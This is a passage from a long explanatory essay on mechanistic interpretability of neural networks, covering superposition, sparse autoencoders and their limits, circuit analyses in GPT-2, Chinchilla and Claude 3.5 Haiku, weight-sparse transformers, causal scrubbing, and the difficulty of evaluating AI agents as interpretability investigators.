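A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A standard argument about random directions shows that at least e^(nε²/4) of them fit without the cosine of the angle between any two exceeding ε in absolute value. For ε = 0.2, which keeps every pair within 12° of perpendicular, that is at least about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and, because doubling n squares the bound, about 485 million in 2,000.

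Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compute absolute values in superposition, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. They suggest that a real network may in effect be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. If they are right, researchers who reconstructed the larger network could read it unit by unit, as those who see networks as programs hope to. But the reconstruction would leave out the interference and the mistakes it causes, like the phantom feature 2, which are part of what the real network does. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

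### Two ways to spread information

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that people use the word "distributed" for two quite different things. He borrows an example about coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. Four colours and four shapes give 16 possible objects, which a network of on/off units could represent in several ways.

| Code | Units needed | How it represents a green square |
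|---|---|---|
| A unit for each coloured shape | 16 | The "green square" unit is on |
| A unit for each colour and each shape | 8 | The "green" and "square" units are both on |
| An arbitrary pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | Units 1, 3 and 4 are on |

Olah calls the eight-unit code "composition". It spreads every object over two units, but each unit keeps one meaning, so eight units can represent all 16 objects. The number of units saved grows quickly. With ten properties that each have ten possible values, 100 units can represent 10 billion objects. The four-unit code takes superposition to its limit and needs the fewest units, but none of them has a meaning, and a later unit generally can't identify all the green objects from a weighted sum of its inputs.

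Using more of one strategy leaves less space for the other. A set of m on/off units can store m features that appear in any combination, or up to 2ᵐ items that never appear together. Because most real features are rare, a network can mix the two. For example, units A and B might both turn on for green, and units D and E for square. The directions A + B and D + E then each have one meaning, though no single unit does.

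Composition is no obstacle to the program view, however many units it involves, because an investigator can learn the features one at a time, but superposition is an obstacle at least until someone finds the directions that correspond to individual features. Superposition may also hide larger patterns, because features that seldom occur together interfere least, and so a network works best when unrelated features share the same units. Olah hopes that the features, once separated, will form families, such as a feature for each word in each language. People could then understand millions of features as they understand a large database, by knowing how it is organised. His most ambitious hope is for a complete list of a model's features, which might let researchers check a claim such as "this model will never lie" against everything the model can represent.

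### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the hidden features from the activations alone. It is a second network with a single middle layer, usually much wider than the layer under study. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe how it works. In the simplest version, it takes a list of activations x and computes

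- f = max(0, Ex + b)
- x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists the strengths of the features in a learned dictionary, each column of the table D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

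In the pentagon network, a point in the direction of feature 2 could be described as a certain distance to the right plus a certain distance up, using two dictionary entries. A dictionary containing the five arrows can describe the same point with one entry, so the penalty should push the autoencoder towards the arrows.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and extracted many features that people could interpret. Within a year, researchers had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The results encouraged supporters of the program view, who hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's true variables.

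### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

If a network has one true list of features, a perfect dictionary should be unique and complete, and no entry should divide into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by training eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

Some features in the larger dictionaries carried information that the smaller ones lacked. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar. Other features were finer versions of those in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this kind of splitting with base64, a way of writing computer data as text, where one feature became three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

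Features also merged, which is a more serious problem than splitting, because splitting only adds detail. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. An autoencoder could describe every object using six features, with two active at a time, or nine features, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. The penalty on active features favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even though the network itself uses the simpler pair. An autoencoder can therefore replace a compositional code with a longer list of special cases, and hide the structure that would have made the network easy to understand.

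To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the matching feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, where chance was 20 per cent. The parts reproduced only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so this breakdown was also incomplete.

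Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a true list, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They are unsure whether a true list exists. Their result is evidence against treating the autoencoder as a decompiler, but we would expect the same result if a network had definite variables and the sparsity penalty distorted them.

Dictionaries also leave something unexplained. These figures come from the same GPT-2 autoencoders. The last column shows how well the model performs when the rebuilt activations are put back into it, on a scale from 0 per cent (the layer's activations all set to zero) to 100 per cent (the intact model).

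| Features in the dictionary | Error in the rebuilt activations | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

A dictionary 128 times larger removed 58 per cent of the error, and each doubling helped less than the one before. The missing 2 per cent is larger than it sounds, because it is measured against a model with a blank layer, which hardly works at all. In 2024, OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through its own autoencoder and found that the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing. The shrinking gains are consistent with two explanations. The remaining error could consist of rare features that a still larger dictionary would catch, or it could be an endless tail that no dictionary would fully capture, as the brain view predicts.

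### Plausible features without learning

A feature can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automated methods still produced plausible descriptions of the features. A random network reacts differently to different words, so a feature can respond to one word or a group of similar ones without reflecting anything the network has learned.

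Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial activations built from known features. The activations had 100 dimensions and combined 3,200 features, about 20 of them present at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth found 43 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9 per cent and the others still found almost none. The method can therefore recover hidden features under favourable conditions, but reproducing the activations well doesn't show that it has done so.

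They then restricted what autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B could learn. In one version, every direction in the dictionary had to stay within about 37° of a random starting direction. This version reproduced 79 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for a normal autoencoder. It did about as well as the normal one on tests of how easily people could describe the features and how precisely researchers could use them to edit facts in the model.

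The directions in this version were only partly random, because each could turn by up to 37°. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a 37° turn can raise that to 0.6 for almost any target, so the handicapped autoencoder could still learn a good deal. With completely random directions, the share of variation explained fell to 58 per cent and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But these directions did nearly as well as learned ones on a test of whether a single feature could identify a property such as a profession or programming language, because with more than 73,000 features to choose from, one will often match by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

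Autoencoders also gave disappointing results in practical trials. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, especially kinds of request absent from the training data. The team scaled back its work on autoencoders. The classifier finds one direction in the activations, so the model did represent harmfulness in a simple way, but the autoencoder had failed to capture it well. The result is stronger evidence against autoencoders than against the idea that features are directions.

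### Regions that recur when features do not

Many features recur when researchers train a new autoencoder on the same data, which suggests that those features are not arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in almost none. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, but the features' descriptions could still score well. Of these two measures, only stability distinguished the trained network from the random one.

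Removing stable features also harmed the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used more unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

The unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the space, so they were not simply noise. If several features lie in one plane, one autoencoder may describe a point in it as 3 steps east and 4 steps north, and another as 5 steps along a diagonal. The directions differ, but the plane is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 made-up features in 32 dimensions. The 80 ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, while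 the 20 that shared a plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region takes up the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so knowing where it is narrows the search only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

If networks are like programs, independent investigations of one network should agree. The 96 autoencoders agree on the individual features in about half the dictionary, and for much of the rest they agree only on a region. However, they are all of the same type, so their results are not independent. If the sparsity penalty favours one feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", every run may make the same mistake.

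### Features that are curves

Some variables don't fit a list of separate directions, however good the dictionary. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the GPT-2 features for the days of the week lie on a circle. A dictionary with seven entries can rebuild the activations for every day, but it doesn't record that Monday follows Sunday. Similarly, an investigator who found 113 separate features for the modular addition network's 113 numbers would miss the rotation that the network uses to add them.

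In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a richer example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To tell whether the next word will fit in a text with lines of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line has used. They found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Each autoencoder feature responded to a range of counts and so covered one piece of the curve, much as some cells in an animal's brain fire only when the animal is in one part of a room.

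The bending lets later units detect particular counts. If the count were a position on a straight line, a unit with a single threshold could respond to "more than 40" but not to "about 40". On a circle, the point for 40 lies furthest in its own direction, so a threshold can pick out the counts near it. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count to align it, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line's width. The heads then respond most strongly when the line is nearly full.

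In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined such curved features more generally. They showed that an autoencoder can satisfy its sparsity penalty and rebuild a curve accurately by using features that each cover part of it. In practice, the autoencoders divided some stretches more finely than necessary and covered others several times over. The researchers recommend methods that look for whole curves, either directly or by grouping an autoencoder's features afterwards.

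Curved features are a problem for a catalogue of single directions, but less of a problem for the program view. A position on a curve is still a variable, and the line-breaking mechanism uses it in a definite way. Describing the curve once is also much shorter than describing every tile, so some of the special cases in a dictionary may come from the method of description.

### Taking the weights apart

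An autoencoder describes what a network represents rather than its weights, which are the program in Olah's comparison. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with the aim that only a few components matter on any one input. To enforce this, the training procedure predicts which components are unnecessary for an input, removes random amounts of them and penalises any change in the output.

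One of its test cases is the kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues used. In the pentagon version, the weights form a table with two rows and five columns, and each column is one feature's arrow. The correct answer is five components, each containing one of the columns and zeros everywhere else. If only feature 3 is present, deleting the other four components doesn't change the output, because each missing arrow gives a reading of 0 and the negative b keeps the corresponding output at zero.

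Decomposing a network's weights into components has an advantage over autoencoders if the aim is to leave nothing out. The components have to add up to the network's own weights, so they can't describe a different network that happens to produce similar activations. But researchers still have to work out what each component does, and success on a toy model with a known answer doesn't show that a language model's weights can be decomposed as cleanly.

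### Networks that survive the loss of a layer

Hendrycks and Hiscott treat it as evidence for the brain view that models can still work after losing whole layers. How well a network works after such a loss depends heavily on its wiring. In 2016, Andreas Veit and colleagues deleted single layers from two kinds of image network. In an older design, where each layer receives only the output of the layer before, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network, where each layer adds its output to a running total, most deletions barely affected accuracy. Information can pass through or around each residual layer, so three layers give eight routes from input to output, and deleting one layer leaves four. The older design has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it.

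Each layer of a transformer also adds its output to a running total. In 2024, Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted single layers of language models or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models typically kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy at predicting the next word, although deleting the first layer reduced it much more. The same year, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of a large model, retrained it briefly, and saw little change in its scores on multiple-choice questions.

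These figures show less robustness than they seem to, because a multiple-choice score is a coarse measure and even a 5 per cent loss of accuracy on each word adds up over a long answer. Ordinary programs can also survive the loss of a step. For example, a program can estimate the square root of 2 by repeatedly averaging a guess with 2 divided by that guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.4142, and leaving out one of the three steps produces an error of less than 0.2 per cent. If neighbouring layers of a transformer refine a shared estimate in a similar way, the transformer could lose one and still be running a definite algorithm. The experiments do count against the simpler view that every layer performs its own indispensable step.

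### How networks compensate for damage

Networks also keep working after losing smaller parts, partly through self-repair. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that supply the right name to complete a sentence. When they removed all these heads at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little took over.

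In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that later layers of a language model compensated for the loss of an attention layer. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might lead a network to develop backups, so dropout could not explain the compensation.

In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text by removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They compared each head's direct contribution to the output with how much the output changed when they removed it. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another, and sometimes the model overcorrected. They traced part of the repair to specific causes, and neither of the two they highlighted is a backup component that becomes active only when another fails.

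The first arises because a transformer divides its final activations by their overall size before producing its output. Suppose the activations have a strength of 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction, for an overall size of 10 and a score of 0.6. Removing a head that contributes 2 to the answer would lower the score to 0.4 if the overall size stayed at 10. But the size also falls, to 8.94, so the score is 0.45, and the loss is about a quarter smaller than expected. In Rushing and Nanda's measurements, this effect repaired up to about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution.

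The second involves small sets of units that normally counteract what a head has written. If a head adds 4 to the answer and later units subtract 2 in response, the net effect is 2. Removing the head leaves the later units with nothing to counteract, so the answer loses 2 instead of the expected 4. No other part has taken over the head's function, although the smaller loss looks like compensation.

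Self-repair fits the program view where researchers can identify the backup heads, rescaling or opposing units responsible. Its variation between texts and the part that nobody has traced are more compatible with the brain view.

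## How far large language models have been explained

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one of the first circuits to be followed from end to end in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They studied how the model continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit includes attention heads that supply the name and backup heads that take over when researchers remove those heads. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, although the right name's average probability is only 49 per cent.

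### A circuit for choosing a name

An attention head scores each earlier word, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from each word in proportion to its weight. In this circuit, one group of heads detects that the name John has already appeared. A second group uses that signal to lower John's scores in a third group, the "name movers", which copy whichever name they attend to.

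Suppose a name mover would otherwise give equal scores to Mary and to both occurrences of John. Each occurrence of a name would get a third of its attention, so the head would copy John more strongly than Mary. The shares depend exponentially on the scores, so lowering both of John's scores by 3 raises Mary's share to 91 per cent.

Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names. They calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time. For an average head, the figure was under 20 per cent.

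The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. One group makes the model less likely to choose the right name, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this stops the model from being too confident. They also left out the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary units that sit alongside the attention heads in each layer of a transformer. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not explain what these MLPs contribute.

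The researchers proposed three standards for a circuit. It should do the task as well as the whole model, contain every part the model uses for the task, and contain nothing else. Their own circuit did better than a simpler one but failed the hardest of the tests. The model also makes mistakes, and an account of how it finds the right name doesn't explain them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent in its own run of the task, though such figures depend on which sentences are used and how the answers are scored.

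### The right letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a model about 600 times as large. They studied how Chinchilla, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the matching letter (A, B, C or D). They did not study how it identifies the answer. Producing the letter is harder for language models than it looks. Chinchilla picked the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while a version with a tenth of the weights scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing.

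When Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, 45 of its 5,200 attention heads and MLPs account for 80 per cent of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter, not counting components that work against it. Some of these heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the signals that steer this attention into three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The compressed signals seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third item".

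If that explanation is right, the heads should attend to F when the options are labelled Q, X, F and M and the third is correct. When the researchers tried random letters like these, the explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The variable they had found had a meaning a person could state, but it was not quite the one the model was using. They also couldn't satisfactorily explain why the two parts with the largest direct effects mattered much less once they included indirect effects.

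### Attribution graphs

Both studies treated whole attention heads as the basic parts, although one head can do many unrelated things. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that used features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

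The researchers first build a replacement model, in which features replace the MLPs. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word, and its error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was 21.7 per cent.

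Used alone, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller model with 18 layers, using words that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers then correct the copy. At each layer they add an error term, the difference between the true output and the rebuilt one, and they fix every attention head's shares at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

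With these corrections, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. Another feature contributes its activation times the weight between the two. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 1 from an error term. Features then account for seven eighths of its input. If the same is true one step further back, only 49/64 of the influence, or about 77 per cent, can be traced through both steps.

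Ameisen and colleagues report that in one representative graph from the 18-layer model, features supplied 80 per cent of the input to the parts that mattered, but they could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer all the way back to the prompt.

A raw graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the weaker ones and group similar features by hand. This loses information too. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

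Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The graph also contained direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

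The researchers found evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line, although they had set out to show that it doesn't. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

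### Adding 36 and 59

Addition shows most clearly what the method can reveal, because researchers can check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Haiku's features form two main paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits to get the last digit of the sum, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

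The last-digit path depends on features that work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a neat reason why some intermediate step is needed. Suppose a single unit tried to detect that two numbers add up to 5. Its activation would be max(0, u(a) + v(b)), where u and v are what the two numbers contribute. It must be on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and off for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

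If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit comes on for a wrong sum. The two-switch problem needs a middle layer for much the same reason.

The model also uses the same table entries in unexpected contexts. For example, the "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Supporters of the program view would expect this reuse, since programmers call one routine from many places.

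Other evidence fits this explanation less neatly. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. When asked how it got 95, Haiku describes the textbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned from human-written text how to explain sums, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

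In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a set of partial rules that each favour certain answers and together produce the right one. Ameisen and colleagues found matching features in Haiku. Almost none represented the full answer until the last layers, which the researchers contrast with "a coherent procedural program". They also found that the rules feed into one another in an orderly way, so they call the system a graph of heuristics instead of a bag.

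Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a more program-like description by studying how models represent numbers. They found a few dimensions that track a number's size and its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those dimensions preserved much of the models' ability to add, which is consistent with the models using the "clock" method that small networks use for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are largely another way of describing the same method, though some, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

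The word "heuristics" makes this sound closer to the brain view than it is. Combining the two paths is a sound procedure, because a sum's last digit and an estimate of its size that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine the sum. The model makes that estimate using many overlapping rules of varying precision, and this part is hard to describe briefly.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in those cases.

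The most serious gap is that the method can't explain why an attention head attended where it did, because it fixes each head's attention weights in advance. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but leaves out how the model picked 1945 from the three options. The Chinchilla study worked with cruder parts, but it at least addressed how the model got from the right answer to its letter.

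Error terms can also leave a behavior unexplained. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. And because a graph shows only active features, it can leave out cases where a behavior depends on one feature keeping another inactive.

Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active in all of them, and larger transcoders had narrower features. Features can also be mislabeled. Even in arithmetic, the researchers at first took the "6 plus 9" feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", and they noticed the error only when they looked at the full set of sums. No such check exists for features related to, for example, refusing a request.

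The replacement model may also get the right outputs in a different way from the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over the layers after that.

Anthropic also reports in its summary that understanding each circuit takes a few hours of work, on prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one predicted word, so at two hours per graph, explaining a 500-word reply would take 1,000 hours.

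Lindsey and colleagues call the complexity of the mechanisms their most consistent finding, and write that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully. Because they set out to reverse-engineer the model, their finding is some of the better evidence for the brain view. However, part of the graph's size may come from the tool, since a transcoder that splits one concept into dozens of narrow features will enlarge any graph built from those features.

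Anthropic began to fill the largest gap a few months later, when *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to show which features lead a head to attend to a particular word. Anthropic also released software for making graphs of openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since collaborated on replications and extensions, published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Because Anthropic took part, these are not fully independent checks. In a July 2026 review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann still judge methods of explanation to be far from accounting for everything such models do.

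### Networks trained to have few connections

Better tools may not be enough to explain a model whose functions are badly tangled. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that the influences on attention that Kamath and colleagues measured are spread over many heads and seldom form simple circuits. Gao's team at OpenAI therefore trained new models to be less tangled from the start.

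After every step, one training procedure keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A unit with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

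The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in this circuit, most of their connections lie outside it.

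A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the whole text so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. This is a poor way to count because the average also depends on the length of the text, and anyone who knows the mechanism can predict when it will fail.

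| Text so far | Opening brackets | Length in symbols | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The numbers in this example are invented, but the real model made both kinds of mistake. Gao and colleagues had used the mechanism to predict how the model would behave on unfamiliar inputs, so they understood at least this one behaviour in the second of the five senses.

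Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and prediction, but the researchers have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models will never match the leading ones.

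The researchers also examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions. Six components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

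### From sparse models to ordinary ones

These results could mean that language models can be understood, or only that a network becomes understandable when its designers force it to be. In the second case, they would be weak evidence about the networks people use. Later work gives the second interpretation some support. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

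Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model. At each layer, a "bridge" translates the activations of one model into those of the other. Training penalises any difference between the output of the ordinary model alone and the output of a run that starts in one model and crosses into the other.

The researchers could then change a readable unit in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. When they altered the unit for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. Altering a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

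The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use the same mechanism. But two models can fail on the same inputs for different reasons, just as two networks can add correctly by different methods. The bridges are better evidence because they test a link between the internal workings of the two models. So far, that evidence comes from two small behaviours in one four-layer model.

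In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao says the new circuits explain behaviours about as complex as choosing a name, but with half a dozen attention channels and units. The older circuit for choosing a name had 26 heads of 64 channels each and left out the MLPs. He grants that explaining a model built to be interpretable is not quite the same achievement as explaining one that wasn't, but guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models too.

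### Testing whether an explanation is complete

Wang's and Gao's teams both tested their circuits by replacing every activation outside the circuit with its average, but they averaged over different text. Wang and colleagues used sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. These averages still carried the information that a name came next, so the circuit only had to determine which name. Gao and colleagues averaged over all kinds of code, which preserves much less information. They also removed the circuit and left everything else in place, and performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

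Averages can still make an explanation look more complete than it is. For example, a head outside the circuit might add 5 to the right answer's score on half of all texts and subtract 5 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so fixing it at that average removes its effect, and the circuit seems complete without it.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is designed to be a stricter test. It replaces activations with ones the model produced on other inputs, chosen so that the output should not change if the explanation is right. If the explanation calls a head irrelevant, its activation can come from any text. The head in the example would then push the answer up or down by 5 at random, and the resulting errors would show that the explanation was wrong to leave it out.

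The method also tests an explanation's claims about the parts inside the circuit. If a unit represents only the type of quotation mark, its activations on any two double-quoted texts should be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues accept that they would need some form of this test to be fully confident in their circuits, and that they have not yet met that standard.

Gao was discussing tests like these when he remarked that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics. He does not list individual results. A technique can score zero even if it has taught researchers something, because small errors multiply in a deep network. If an explanation preserved 90 per cent of the relevant signal at each of 18 layers, only 15 per cent would reach the end. But the zero scores do mean that no current explanation can replace the mechanism it describes under the strictest conditions.

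Gao also thinks researchers have little incentive to attempt stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive in a paper than a circuit that passed an easier test. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

### AI systems as investigators

Much of the hope for closing these gaps rests on automation. If each circuit takes a person hours or a day to explain, and a large model has an enormous number of circuits, software will have to analyse most of them. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be too big for people to understand unaided. They suspect that a lack of good basic parts for describing models is holding back automated research, and that sparse circuits might supply those parts. Ameisen and colleagues used an automated system to suggest labels for features, but generally found human labels more reliable.

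AI agents can now run such investigations themselves, but judging their results is difficult. One test is to ask an agent to rediscover a circuit that people have already found, but an agent that knows the published research could report the right circuit without discovering anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, describing the circuit for choosing a name by citing the published research. GPT-5 listed the name movers and the heads that suppress the repeated name, and gave reference numbers for particular heads. It also credited the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

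Networks with newly planted circuits would make a fairer test, because agents could not have memorized a published answer. But to extend what is known about language models, agents would have to produce explanations that pass causal scrubbing on models nobody has explained before.

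## How similar brains and artificial networks are

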